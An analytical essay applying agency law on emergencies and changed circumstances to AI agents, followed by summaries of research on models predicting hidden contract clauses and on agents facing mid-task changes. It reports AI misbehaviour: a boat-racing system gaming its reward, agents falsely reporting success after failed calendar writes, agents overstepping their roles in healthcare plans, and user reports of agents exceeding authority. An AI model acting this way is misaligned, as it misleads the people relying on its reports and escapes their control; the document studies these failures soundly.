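Section 2.02 of the *Restatement (Third)*, as quoted by Open Casebook, gives an agent authority for acts the principal has indicated or implied, and for those "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The test is how the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes and objectives "when the agent determines how to act", so an instruction that clearly authorised a sale in January may not authorise it in March. This test also protects agents from being judged in hindsight. If the town announces the station the day after an honest sale, the agent has done nothing wrong.

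An emergency expands an agent's authority only if the principal can't be reached, but a change in circumstances can reduce that authority even when the principal is easy to reach. This makes sense when stopping is harmless, as when the agent can leave the field unsold for a day and telephone the landowner. But an agent that stops paying for conference insurance because the event looks likely to be cancelled could leave the firm without cover if the event goes ahead.

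Section 109 also does not specify how large a change must be to end the agent's authority. An agent may still sell a field at the agreed price if its value has risen by 5 per cent, but not if it has quadrupled. For changes between these, an agent who can ask the principal has little reason to guess.

### Fast messages and slow answers

In *Brown v Nelson* (Midpage), an American court observed that the emergency rules came from a time when people could not reach a distant owner in time. It thought modern communications left "but little room for an expansion" of the doctrine. The parties in that case were neighbours, and one could have gone to see the other.

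On this reasoning, the doctrine should almost never apply when the agent has a phone and an email account. That is right for cases like *Springer*, but a message that arrives immediately may still not be answered in time. The owner of the wheat in Manila received the salvors' request and ignored it. A manager who is asleep with her phone switched off until seven in the morning cannot give an instruction before then.

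The English and American rules may treat that manager differently. Sumption describes English agency of necessity as requiring that communication be impossible, while section 47 requires only that it be impracticable. The American wording suits modern conditions better because what matters to the principal is whether an answer can arrive in time to prevent the harm. But it is also easier to abuse, since an agent could email an unmonitored address at two in the morning, wait ten minutes, and treat the silence as permission.

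Jordan's demand for diligence in the first *Mangola* case is a useful check on this. An agent should use the channel most likely to wake someone, and if that person does not answer, it should try someone else with authority over the matter. In a case about refrigerated rail freight that reached the Supreme Court of Iowa (1923), the trial judge had similarly told the jury that an emergency might give extra power to the company's most senior representative present. If a program cannot reach the events manager, an employee on the spot with authority over catering is better placed to decide than the program is.

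The flour's owner also argued that the master should have written while he was still waiting at Batavia. Latham answered that the master had no need to, which is convincing for a master in a port under attack but less so for an AI agent that can send a message with almost no effort. An agent that learns at six in the evening that a caterer is in trouble, but doesn't ask about it until midnight, has helped to create its own emergency, because at six it could have asked the manager what to do if the caterer cancelled.

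The firm can also reduce the problem by naming someone to call at night or by giving the agent permission in advance to spend a fixed sum on emergencies. AI developers have also published general rules on when their models should act and when they should ask.

### Three hundred lunches at one in the morning

At one in the morning on the day of the Lyon conference, the caterer, whose staff are ill, writes to the firm's AI agent to cancel. The caterer has already packed 300 cold lunches, priced at 7,500 euros, but it has to empty its cold room at five and will throw them away unless somebody collects them. The events manager wakes at seven. The agent has 1,500 euros left under its spending limit, and a refrigerated van would cost 280 euros for the night. What follows is an inference from the cases above.

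The agent should telephone the manager, since a message may go unread until seven. If she does not answer, it should try her deputy and anyone else with authority over the catering. It should tell them about the five o'clock deadline, the price of the van, and what it will do if it hears nothing. If the deputy answers at two and says to let the lunches go, the agent should follow that instruction even if it thinks the van is a better idea.

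If nobody answers, the agent should book the van. The salvors could rent a warehouse in their own name and ask for the money later, but an AI agent has no money of its own and cannot make a contract for itself, so the booking commits the firm. The agent therefore needs the stricter kind of authority, which binds a principal to a third party. It probably has that authority without relying on the emergency, because the January instruction told it to arrange the catering, the van costs less than what remains of the budget, and keeping the food cold is incidental to serving it.

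Selling the lunches to an all-night café would be harder to defend than using a van, because the food would be gone by the time the manager woke, whereas a van would have preserved it and left the choice to her. But if the agent cannot find a van, the firm will lose the lunches at five anyway. Letting a food bank collect them would then leave the firm no worse off, and is much easier to defend than the railway's sale of the tomatoes.

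Suppose another caterer offers 300 fresh lunches for 9,000 euros, but needs an answer by four. Accepting would put the agent 7,500 euros over its spending limit. The example of the factor who sells below the fixed price supports accepting. Section 47 supports it less, because that section covers situations the instructions do not deal with, and the firm did set a limit on spending. The loss is also too small to justify breaking the limit, since if the agent declines, the guests may have to buy their own sandwiches, which would be embarrassing for the firm but not a disaster.

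The agent also has an instruction to pay this caterer the last 3,750 euros at six. Because the caterer has cancelled, the agent should doubt that the firm still wants to make the payment, and can hold it for an hour. But the caterer made the lunches, and the firm may owe something for them. At seven the manager can decide how much to pay and who will hand out the 300 lunches from the van.

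## Predicting what the author would have said: an experiment with hidden contract terms

The agent responsible for 300 cold lunches had nobody awake to ask, so it had to work out what the events manager would have wanted. Judges have the same task when a contract or will contains no answer, and lawyers have long doubted that judges do it well. But they had almost no measurements to go on until two law professors hid clauses in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict them. Such predictions matter for programs as well as courts, for reasons given in an older argument about AI.

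### The robot and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objective that a designer gives an AI system to an incomplete contract. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying to earn a high score, and the designer writes a reward function that sets the score. An ideal function would give the right score for every action in every situation, just as a complete contract would set a worker's reward for everything the worker might do, but nobody can write either one. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to score highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Designers leave gaps for much the same reasons as people who draft contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

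In their main example, taken from earlier research, a robot earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room. One day there is a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase. She knows her employer could charge her for it or fire her, and she would feel ashamed of breaking it. Law, custom and shared norms supply a term that her contract lacks. The two researchers conjecture that any robust way of aligning AI with human aims will have to draw on similar outside sources.

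Under the paper's proposal, the robot would need to predict how the community would judge an action in its context and count likely disapproval against it, rather than follow a list of norms. If the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, for example, nobody will mind if the vase breaks, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. The paper leaves open how to build such a system, and whether robots would need something like courts to settle doubtful cases. It also treats learning a community's norms as a different research problem from learning one person's preferences. That difference matters for standing instructions, because an instruction's author may want something that most people would not.

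*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A model rewarded for helpful answers may learn to write long ones, because long answers score well even when they do not help. Norms also change after training, so a model trained mainly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic may still treat remote work as unprofessional.

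They also warn against taking the comparison with contracts too literally. Treating the problem as a contract that somebody has to complete can obscure who gets to write it. They want the people a system affects to have a continuing say in its aims. This concern is stronger for a public chatbot than for one firm's conference agent, where it is fairly clear whose wishes count.

### Hiding a clause

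Arbel and Hoffman borrowed their method from machine learning, where researchers hide part of a text and train a model to predict it. They took signed contracts and removed a clause covering what should happen if some event occurred. They then wrote a dispute that the clause would settle and asked readers to predict the outcome from the rest of the contract. Because Arbel and Hoffman knew what the parties had written, they could mark the answers right or wrong. Asking the parties would have worked less well, because people in a dispute have a reason to remember an agreement that suits them.

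The main experiment used three contracts from PACER, a paid database of American court records, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Readers chose among four answers in random order, so a guesser would be right 25 per cent of the time. Those who chose correctly got a second question about the details of the hidden clause. A guesser would get both right about 6 per cent of the time.

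The human readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. The researchers also ran six language models twenty times each, without access to the web or other tools. These were leading models when the researchers recruited the public sample. The researchers kept them rather than switch to newer ones, whose training data might have included the contracts or news of the study.

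### The injured artist

One contract was between a talent agency and the Chicago rapper Polo G, whose name the researchers removed. His fee was $40,000 plus travel expenses. In the invented dispute, the artist slips and falls shortly before the concert and has to cancel, but the agency still wants its commission.

Readers could answer that the agency gets nothing, either because there is no fee to take a commission from or because a medical emergency cancels all payments. They could also answer that it gets the full commission for arranging the deal, or only part of it. Each answer seems sensible, so common sense alone does not settle the question.

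The rest of the contract contains some evidence. The visible part of the clause treats the agency's obligations to the artist as met once it has brokered an agreement with the concert's promoter. Elsewhere, the contract requires an artist who cancels because of an accident to return any deposits if the show cannot be rescheduled, and provides that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". These terms suggest that the agency earns its commission by brokering the agreement, whether or not the concert takes place.

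The hidden sentence confirmed this. It gave the agency its commission even if the performance did not take place "for whatever reason", unless the agency's own gross negligence was to blame, so the correct answer was the full commission. The correct answer to the second question was that the agency would lose its commission only after serious misconduct or extreme carelessness.

Just 32 per cent of the public answered the first question correctly, while the leading models were right more than 90 per cent of the time. However, the line about cancellations nearly gives away the answer. Arbel and Hoffman reply that the line does not settle how much commission is due or mention gross negligence. Even so, this scenario partly tests whether a reader notices one sentence in a long document, and people, unlike models, get bored. A contract between parties who had never thought about cancellation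 would also not contain such a sentence.

### Who predicted best

In another scenario, an injured worker hires a law firm and the next day accepts $60,000 directly from his employer's lawyers. The hidden clause gives his own lawyers their full percentage, about $20,000, if he settles without them. In the last contract scenario, a tea company tells its bottle supplier that it expects to need an extra 110,000 bottles, then refuses to take them. The hidden clause requires the company to pay for bottles the supplier made in response to a forecast.

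Across the three scenarios, the public was right 55 per cent of the time, law students slightly more often, and lawyers 59 per cent of the time. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The models averaged 88 per cent, ranging from 70 to 100. We cannot learn much about contracts in general from averages over three contracts. On the stricter test of answering both questions correctly, the models scored 54 per cent and people about 26.

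The models lost their advantage over the public in the bottle example. They answered the first question correctly in 84 of 120 runs, about as often as the public, and then got the second question wrong in all 84. In nearly all of those runs, they chose the price listed in the contract's first section, although the hidden clause allowed the supplier to charge the current market price or its material and storage costs.

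Lawyers did worse than the public on this contract. Most of those who got it wrong thought the tea company had to pay only for bottles it had ordered in a signed document. That is a common arrangement, but these two companies had agreed on something else. Experience with normal deals can mislead people about an unusual one.

### How much came from the contract

A model might do well by using the text of the contract, or by relying on patterns common to such contracts. To separate these explanations, Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the title of each contract. They also redrafted the contracts to favour the other side, and ran a larger test on 119 recent commercial contracts filed with the US securities regulator. Guessing would score about 25 per cent in every row of this table.

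| What the models received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The three original contracts | 88% |
| Only the titles of those contracts | 68% |
| The three contracts redrafted to favour the other side | 60% |
| 119 recent contracts | 87% |
| Those among the 119 whose hidden clause followed the usual rule | 94% |
| Those among the 119 whose hidden clause reversed the usual rule | 60% |

With only the titles, the models did as well as before on the lawyers' fee and the bottles, but little better than guessing on the artist's contract. So knowing the kind of deal was enough for two of the three contracts. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one-third from the particular text. This fits the table, where the models scored 63 points above chance with the contracts and 43 points above chance, about two-thirds as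 much, without them.

The models showed a related weakness with the redrafted contracts. Their predictions moved in the direction of the new text, but too little in the researchers' view.

Another test used 145 agreements and asked the models which side should win and what the missing clause said. In disputes whose winner was hard to predict without the contract, giving the models the contract raised their accuracy in picking the winner from 26 to 49 per cent, which is about as accurate as tossing a coin. Another model graded the reconstructed clauses. Across all the agreements, it graded 53 per cent as correct when the models had only a description of the dispute, and 61 per cent when they also had the contract.

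The 119 contracts are better evidence than the original three because they cover many kinds of business, and most were too recent for at least two of the models to have seen in training. However, a language model prepared the questions, and a model judged which clauses followed the usual rule, so the last two rows of the table are approximate. Accuracy was 98 per cent for promissory notes, which are largely standard documents. It was 76 per cent for employment agreements and 61 per cent for clauses on who compensates whom for losses.

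A model that always gave the standard term would have scored close to zero on contracts that reversed it. The models' score of 60 per cent therefore shows that they were using the text of the particular contract. They still gave the wrong answer about two times in five when the parties had wanted something unusual.

The models also tended to fail on the same contracts. Fifteen contracts accounted for about three-quarters of the errors, and all six models failed on the same five. Each of those five reversed a usual rule. One let a company transfer its rights under a license to anyone without asking the owner. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer. If an AI agent checks its prediction with five other models, they may therefore all repeat its mistake.

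### From a hidden clause to an unforeseen event

Arbel and Hoffman accept that a clause somebody hid is different from one nobody wrote. Their experiment most closely resembles a case where the parties agreed on a term but did not write it down. They think it is also a reasonable guide when the parties would have agreed easily if they had thought about the matter. It offers little guidance when the parties disagreed, wanted someone other than a court to decide, or face a question of fairness that does not depend on what they intended.

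Real gaps may be easier to fill than the hidden clauses in the experiment, because people tend to write down what is not obvious, which would make those clauses unusually hard to predict. But real gaps may also be harder, because models have seen many written clauses during training, and the gaps that reach a court may involve events nobody foresaw or questions the parties avoided. Arbel and Hoffman are unsure which effect is larger. For supervening events, the second seems more important, because a model can learn from thousands of clauses about cancelled concerts but very few about a container ship stuck across the Suez Canal.

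The evidence may also be outside the document, as it was in *Engle v. Siegel*, where a lawyer remembered what the couple had told him. Arbel and Hoffman give the example of an Orthodox cantor hired for a Passover Seder at a Miami Beach hotel. The two sides later disputed whether the hotel had to hold a second Seder, and the answer depended on the differing practices of Orthodox and Reform Jews. A model that predicts from the contract's wording could easily miss that difference.

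An instruction to an AI agent usually gives a model less information than a commercial contract does. A contract's price, payment dates and cancellation rules are related, so each is evidence about the others. The January instruction for the Lyon conference is a few lines long. An agent with only that instruction would have to rely mainly on what firms generally want from conferences, and the experiment suggests this works badly when the firm is unusual. Emails and records of earlier conferences would help. None of the experiments tested agents working from such instructions, so applying the results to them is an inference.

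### The case against models as interpreters

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not ready to interpret legal texts for judges. They respond to earlier experiments, including one by Arbel and Hoffman, and make two main objections.

One is that the results are unreliable. Small changes to the question, the model or its settings can reverse the answer, and sometimes that would change who wins a case. They compare this to a survey of one person in which the interviewer makes up the questions on the spot.

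Their other objection would apply even if the answers were stable, because a method can consistently measure the wrong thing. A survey about the temperature of the sun measures only what people believe, however many people answer it. Similarly, a model's prediction of text may not match what the words mean to the people who use them. The three scholars add that a judge's opinion is legitimate because the judge has reasoned from the sources to a conclusion. A model can produce a similar opinion without that reasoning, so good legal prose is no longer evidence that anyone has reasoned through the sources.

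Other critics focus on ordinary meaning, the sense in which most speakers would understand a word. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, argue that people who treat models as authorities on ordinary meaning misunderstand how models work, and warn that users can steer a model towards the answer they already prefer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, conclude that training on vast amounts of text is not enough to prepare a model to judge ordinary meaning. Jonathan Choi, whose work Arbel and Hoffman discuss at length, found that models' legal judgments depend heavily on the wording of the question and the choice of model.

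Arbel and Hoffman hid the clauses to answer the objection about measuring the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and his co-authors had argued that no experiment could show a model's interpretation to be correct, because legal meaning has no answer key. Arbel and Hoffman created one by asking a narrower question. Contract law generally aims to give effect to what the parties intended, and the signed clause is good evidence of that. This reply is convincing for terms the parties agreed on, but it does not help when they had no common intention, and it does not address the objection about legitimacy.

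On reliability, they point out that six differently trained models mostly gave the same answers, even when the order of the options changed. By their recalculation of Choi's results, rewording the question reversed GPT-4.1's verdict at most 3 per cent of the time in two of his five disputes, and between 28 and 52 per cent of the time in two others. All five disputes came from hard appeals, and the typical person in Choi's study differed from the average human answer about as much as the models did.

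These comparisons weaken the claim that models are much more erratic than people. But a person who delegates a task needs to know whether a particular answer is stable, and a comparison of average performance doesn't show that. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that uncertainty can be measured, and an agent could do this by answering the same question worded in several ways. If the answers differ, it has good reason not to act on any of them. Even if they agree, they may all be wrong, as they were for some of the unusual contracts.

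An agent's explanation of its prediction deserves similar caution. Arbel and Hoffman cite research in which models often failed to mention the hints that had influenced their answers. A pointer to a particular email or clause is more useful than a fluent account of the agent's reasoning, because the reader can check it.

### A good prediction does not confer authority

Despite their results, Arbel and Hoffman would treat a model's prediction as evidence rather than let the model decide the case. In a dispute like the one over the bottles, the supplier might report that a model gave an 87 per cent probability that the forecast was binding. The supplier would have to disclose the model, the exact question and the settings. The tea company could then run its own test, and a judge would weigh both results and give reasons for the decision. Arbel and Hoffman also think that judges who want to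 use a model privately should tell the parties beforehand. They think that people would not accept a correct answer from a procedure they considered illegitimate, though they acknowledge that Arbel is more optimistic about models than Hoffman.

They also propose a "choice of model" clause, in which the parties agree in advance which model to consult and how. This would stop each side from searching for a favourable model after a dispute begins. The clause could even have the model settle the question in the first instance. Its answer would then have force because the parties had agreed to that, not because the model was usually right.

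Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a related distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to put a choice into effect, while real authority is the capacity to do it. An AI agent with a company payment card can make many purchases that the company never gave it the right to make, and predicting the company's wishes more accurately does not give it that right. The four trustees in the Jackson case had known Jackson personally, but the court still removed them when they refused to carry out the plan it had approved.

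Prediction can still affect authority, because under American agency law what an agent may do depends partly on what it reasonably believes the principal wants. If an instruction leaves the menu open, a good prediction about the menu helps bring the agent's choice within its authority. A good prediction can also show that an old permission has lapsed. But if the firm has set a spending limit, a prediction that it would agree to raise the limit only gives the agent reason to expect approval when it asks.

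An agent could try to act alone only when its prediction is likely to be right, but those cases are hard to identify. At 88 per cent accuracy, it would make about six mistakes in fifty decisions, and the experiment suggests that most would occur where the firm wants something unusual, which is also where the firm most needs the agent to know its wishes. Arbel and Hoffman tried to find the difficult contracts in advance by screening them with two weaker models. This worked once and failed once, with no reliable gain overall.

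### A speaker breaks her ankle

Suppose a speaker at the Lyon conference breaks her ankle a week before the event and cannot travel. The firm had agreed to pay her 4,000 euros, and neither her contract nor the January instruction mentions cancellation. The firm's AI agent reads the firm's contracts with other speakers. Most of those speakers are paid only if they give their talks, so the agent predicts that the firm would pay her nothing.

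This is probably what an ordinary firm would want. But the events manager may have promised by phone to pay the speaker whatever happened, or may want to keep her goodwill for next year. No payment is due until the end of the month, so the agent loses nothing by asking. It should give its prediction, quote the clauses it relied on, and mention that it found no agreement about illness. The manager can then answer in a few seconds without reading all the contracts.

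The firm could also use the hidden-clause method to decide how much to delegate. It could take forty lines from instructions for past conferences, hide them one at a time, and ask the agent to predict each from the rest of the file. Suppose the agent gets 36 right, and all four mistakes concern payments to people who cancelled. The firm might then let it fill gaps about rooms and menus, but require it to ask about cancellations. Forty lines are a small sample, and they cover only what somebody at the firm thought to write down, so the test would not show how the agent would handle something nobody had planned for, such as a burst pipe in the hall.

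## AI agents tested in situations that change during the task

An AI agent that predicts missing terms well can still fail a firm if it does not notice a change in circumstances. Several research groups tested this in 2026 by changing a task while agents were working on it. In some experiments a user tells the agent about the change, while in others a tool or website changes without warning and the agent has to find out for itself.

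### When the user announces the change

When a user revises a request several times, the old versions stay in the conversation. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test called IntentFlux to measure how much this matters. They took 125 tasks, such as writing a short program, solving a maths problem or querying a database, and turned each into a conversation with a simulated user. The user might ask for one programming language and later switch to another, or add a condition and then withdraw it. At the end, the user asks for the answer without restating the current request. Every conversation leads back to the original task, so the researchers could mark the answers as they would for that task.

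Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, got full marks on 58 to 64 per cent of the tasks when they received the final request in a single message, but on only 18 to 26 per cent after the most heavily revised conversations. Conversation length explains little of this drop. In a separate comparison, the average score out of 1 was 0.78 for single messages, 0.73 for long conversations without revisions, and 0.47 for equally long conversations with revisions.

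The researchers then had another model keep a list of the current requirements for the agent, which raised the agent's average score from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfect list raised it only to 0.55. So old requirements seem to do some harm even when the agent has a correct list of the current ones.

The test is harsher than most real conversations, because few people change the same requirement five times. Its results also apply more to written answers than to actions. When one model worked with live tools, the revisions lowered its partial-credit score by about 0.10, but it fully completed as many tasks as it did without them.

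*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents working on websites handle users' revisions to their instructions. A user might ask for a flight, then ask the agent to avoid overnight flights, then accept an overnight flight if daytime ones cost over $150 more. Each revision arrives when the agent reaches a particular stage, such as seeing the search results. Across 181 tasks, five models had full success rates ranging from 28 per cent (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 43 per cent (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). These figures are approximate because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also marked the results, including its own.

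The revisions may not have caused these low scores. For 30 tasks in which the user only added requirements, the researchers also tested the agents with all the requirements given at the start. Receiving the requirements one at a time improved the result in 32 per cent of comparisons, worsened it in 28 per cent and made no difference in the rest. Adding a requirement doesn't make earlier parts of the conversation outdated, which may explain why IntentFlux found so much more harm. However, the DynaRev tasks in which users replaced a requirement were not consistently harder than those in which they added one.

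### How much work to keep

When a user changes a request partway through a task, the agent also has to decide what to do with the work it has already done. DynaRev compared several approaches using one model. Combining all the instructions so far into one updated request, while leaving the browser where it was, raised the average score from 0.65 to 0.72 and took fewer steps. Resetting the browser and starting again lowered the score to 0.59. Adjusting the aluminium contract instead of ending it had a similar advantage.

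Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, measured how much work an agent wastes by starting again after the user revises a request. In 1,080 simulated travel-planning cases, 43 per cent of the work of starting again after a typical revision went into redoing results that were still valid. However, an agent that kept all its earlier results gave a wrong answer in every case where the user had replaced a preference, which was a third of the total.

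Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, then filtered them by location and then by rating. If the user asks it to check the reviews too, the agent can keep all three results. If the user no longer cares about luxury, the agent can drop the rating filter and keep the rest. If the user now wants to be near the airport, the agent has to redo the location filter and everything after it.

An agent that considers each step separately can get the airport request wrong. It may keep the results of the rating filter because the user said nothing about ratings, even though the filter was applied to hotels in the wrong part of town. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule based only on a step's own requirement can always avoid outdated results and also save as much work as possible, because two steps can have the same requirement when only one of them still has valid input.

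Chowdhury asks the model only what kind of revision the user has made, and an ordinary program then traces the consequences. GPT-4o achieved 44 per cent of the possible savings when it judged every step separately. With the single question it achieved 90 per cent, even when the simulated users phrased their revisions loosely.

The method depends on a reliable record of which steps rely on which requirements. It also assumes that the agent can discard a result freely. An agent can discard a list of hotels this way, but cancelling a coach booking may incur a fee. As in the coronation cases, a decision to stop leaves open what happens to money already spent. Chowdhury tested the method mainly with older models and with revisions that did not come from real users.

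### A calendar that changed without notice

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a tool changes and nobody tells them. In one task, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash adds an event to a calendar and lists Frank and Paul in the "attendees" field. The calendar service saves the event correctly. It later renames the field "guests".

The user now asks for a one-hour event called "Security Review" on 25 March 2026, with Grace and Erin. The agent also receives a current description of the calendar tool, which lists a "guests" field but no "attendees" field. The agent writes "attendees" anyway. The service ignores the unrecognised field, saves an event with no participants, and returns a message accepting the request. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event. When the same model received the same request without having done the earlier task,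 it wrote "guests" and succeeded.

The researchers repeated this kind of comparison over 12,000 times with six models and three small services: a calendar, a task list and a mail program. Some of the changes, like the renamed field, were visible in the tool's description. Others did not appear there, so priority 1 might change from meaning the most urgent to meaning the least urgent without the description showing it.

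When the documentation did not explain what such numbers meant, agents without experience succeeded 63 per cent of the time, mostly by guessing the usual meaning. Agents whose experience was still valid always succeeded, while those with outdated experience succeeded only 23 per cent of the time. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the type of change, and those with outdated experience in 26 to 49 per cent.

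Experience seems to have stopped the agents from checking. Agents with earlier experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6 per cent of runs, whether or not that experience was still valid. One model noted that a field had disappeared from the tool's description but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before." Success fell with more experience, from 46 per cent after one earlier task to 33 per cent after three and 26 per cent after ten.

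This is worrying for standing instructions, because an agent following them does similar things again and again. By analogy with American agency law, an agent that could see the word "guests" should have known that the field had changed, and its earlier success would not excuse the mistake.

### Reminders and checks

Xu and colleagues tried several remedies for outdated experience. These are the results with complete documentation:

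| What the researchers added | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| A version number and a notice that the service had been updated | 50% |
| An instruction at the start of the session to check the documentation | 29% |
| The same instruction next to the new request | 99% |
| An instruction to check the saved result and correct it | 91% |

The position of the instruction made a large difference. When it came at the start of the session, as a standing instruction for both tasks, the agents followed it 98 per cent of the time in the earlier task and 4 per cent of the time in the later one. A firm that tells its agent to check everything before booking should therefore not assume that the agent will still do so months later.

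Repeating the instruction helps only if the documentation contains the answer. When it did not, agents that consulted it succeeded 25 per cent of the time, while agents that checked what the service had saved succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Checking the result is therefore safer, although it more than doubled the number of model calls. One of the six models, Qwen3.8-Flash, checked its results without any reminder and nearly always recovered.

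Agents also copy good habits. When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step to check the saved event, agents repeated that step in 84 per cent of later runs and succeeded in 88 per cent. A firm could therefore include a check in the first few examples an agent works from.

The experiment was limited to short tasks with artificial services, each of which changed in only one detail. None of the six models was a version of GPT, Claude or Gemini, and all of them ran in a very simple program. Commercial products with their own checking steps may do better.

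### Correcting one note and keeping the rest

A change often makes only part of an agent's knowledge out of date. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on sequences of 16 to 32 tasks in 18 simulated environments. There were 352 tasks and 26 unannounced changes in all, and the agents could keep notes from one task to the next. In one example, a delivery directory moves but the delivery policy stays the same. A good agent corrects the location in its notes and keeps the policy, much as the judge in the Barnes case ended the gallery's summer closing without changing the gallery's purpose.

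GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 74 points out of 100 with notes and 25 without. But it averaged only 39 on the first task that each change affected. After that task, no model had correctly recorded more than 38 per cent of the new information, though many updated their notes later.

These figures reflect more than the agent's reliance on outdated information. The agent had never learned some of the missing information, and the tasks that followed a change differed from the others. GPT-6 Astra graded the notes and may have made errors. Still, in a long-running job the first task after a change may be the one that matters. If the Lyon hall changes its delivery entrance the night before the conference and the agent corrects its note two days later, the correction comes too late for the caterer.

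*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents called a tool by its old name after the names had changed. The agents had 28 tools with meaningless names such as "fn_efc8", so they had to learn by trial what each one did. Between tasks, the researchers shuffled seven of the names. Agents used an old name 3.67 times per task with Qwen 3.6 27B, 2.75 times with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2.33 times with Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.93 times with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

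A low count is not always a good sign. GPT-5.4 Mini made almost no outdated calls, but it gave up early and completed no tasks. A high count need not ruin the work either. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every task despite the shuffled names, although it needed about 194 actions for each set of five tasks instead of 116. On average across 15 models, shuffling reduced the share of runs in which an agent completed all five tasks from 32 to 23 per cent. (The paper's headline fall from 93 to 3 per cent also includes the effects of meaningless names, random failures and time limits.)

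Sonnet 5 probably recovered because a wrong name produced an error or an unexpected result. In the calendar task, the service accepted the outdated field, and nothing prompted the agent to look again. Developers of agent tools could help by having the tools reject unrecognized input, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

### Waiting for something that may never happen

Some standing instructions, such as to tell the firm if the railway unions call a strike, require an agent to wait for an event. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks of this kind, set on ten imitation websites. In one, the agent must watch a share price and tell the user when it reaches $500. In 20 of the tasks the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still watching when the test ends.

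The researchers tested GPT-5.4, the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. Each had either a timer or a tool that watched the page and woke the agent when the event seemed to have occurred. Success ranged from 46 to 75 per cent. GPT-5.4 did best with the watching tool. With only a timer, it gave up too early in six of the 20 tasks where nothing happened, compared with one when it had the watching tool. In one case it correctly reported that it had checked the chats and found no message of the kind the user wanted, but the user had asked it to keep looking.

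Most tests lasted ten minutes. In tests extended to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 69 per cent of tasks with the watching tool and 56 per cent with the timer. The typical cost per task was $0.48 with the watching tool and $4.65 with the timer. Even the longer tests were far shorter than a task such as watching for a strike all summer.

The 20 tasks without an event also have a weakness, because an agent that never reports anything passes all of them. GPT-4o with a timer passed all 20, but fewer than half of the tasks overall.

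OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model built for long tasks kept trying where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. That persistence would help with the watching tasks, in which the user never stops wanting the answer. It would be less useful in an agent that kept watching for a rail strike after the firm had moved its conference to another month.

### When something more important comes up

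An agent may also have to put its task aside because something else matters more. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 twelve healthcare jobs, such as registering patients in an emergency department or monitoring a sleep clinic overnight. Each job went through three stages, with growing problems with the equipment, the patient and the staffing. At each stage, the model wrote what it would do. Each model went through each job five times, for a total of 120 sequences.

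In the mildest stage of the patient's trouble, only five of the 120 plans changed, suspended, replaced or postponed the original paperwork task or its priority. In the most serious stage, 115 did. The number of plans that involved human help rose from ten to 120.

The result is weaker evidence that agents abandon a task when they should. The researchers put postponing, altering and abandoning a task in the same category, and they recorded whether a plan changed the task without judging whether it should have. The model's instructions described the emergencies plainly, whereas a real agent might have to find them among ordinary messages. The models also only wrote plans, and the calendar experiment showed that an agent can describe a success that did not happen.

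At the most serious stage, only 62 of the 120 plans made a specific request for help to an identifiable person or team. A plan to "escalate to staff" may leave everyone thinking that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Courts require an emergency agent to try to contact the owner, but this requirement would be of little use if the agent could meet it by sending a vague message to nobody in particular.

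Some plans went beyond the agent's job. In one, an agent responsible for registration told a patient with a bleeding hand to keep firm pressure on the bandage. Few people would object to that, and it resembles the limited emergency authority of a ship's master. But 49 of the 120 plans in the most serious stage went beyond the agent's role in some way, and the count does not separate sensible first aid from advice that only a nurse should give.

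### What users complain about

Experiments like these use situations that researchers invented. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) instead examines ordinary use, drawing on 163,487 posts about AI agents written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 4,367 posts in which users described an agent handling a delegated task in a way they had not expected. The complaints included agents that exceeded their authority, claimed to have done things they had not, or used up time and money without making progress.

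These numbers are not failure rates. Nearly three-quarters of the posts that described failures came from three programming communities, and people are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a dull one. The model that sorted the posts was usually right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. The researchers used the posts to find out what kinds of failure occur, and they warn that neither posts nor people's unprompted memories are a reliable guide to how often they happen.

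They also presented specific scenarios to 73 experienced users. One of the problems these users had met most often was agents that kept running without making progress. The users rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice.

That last finding is a particular problem when circumstances change, because people can complain only about failures they discover. In Xu and colleagues' tests with complete documentation, agents reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. A user who receives such a report has no reason to complain until nobody comes to the meeting, and may then blame the guests rather than the agent.

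### A task that has lost its point

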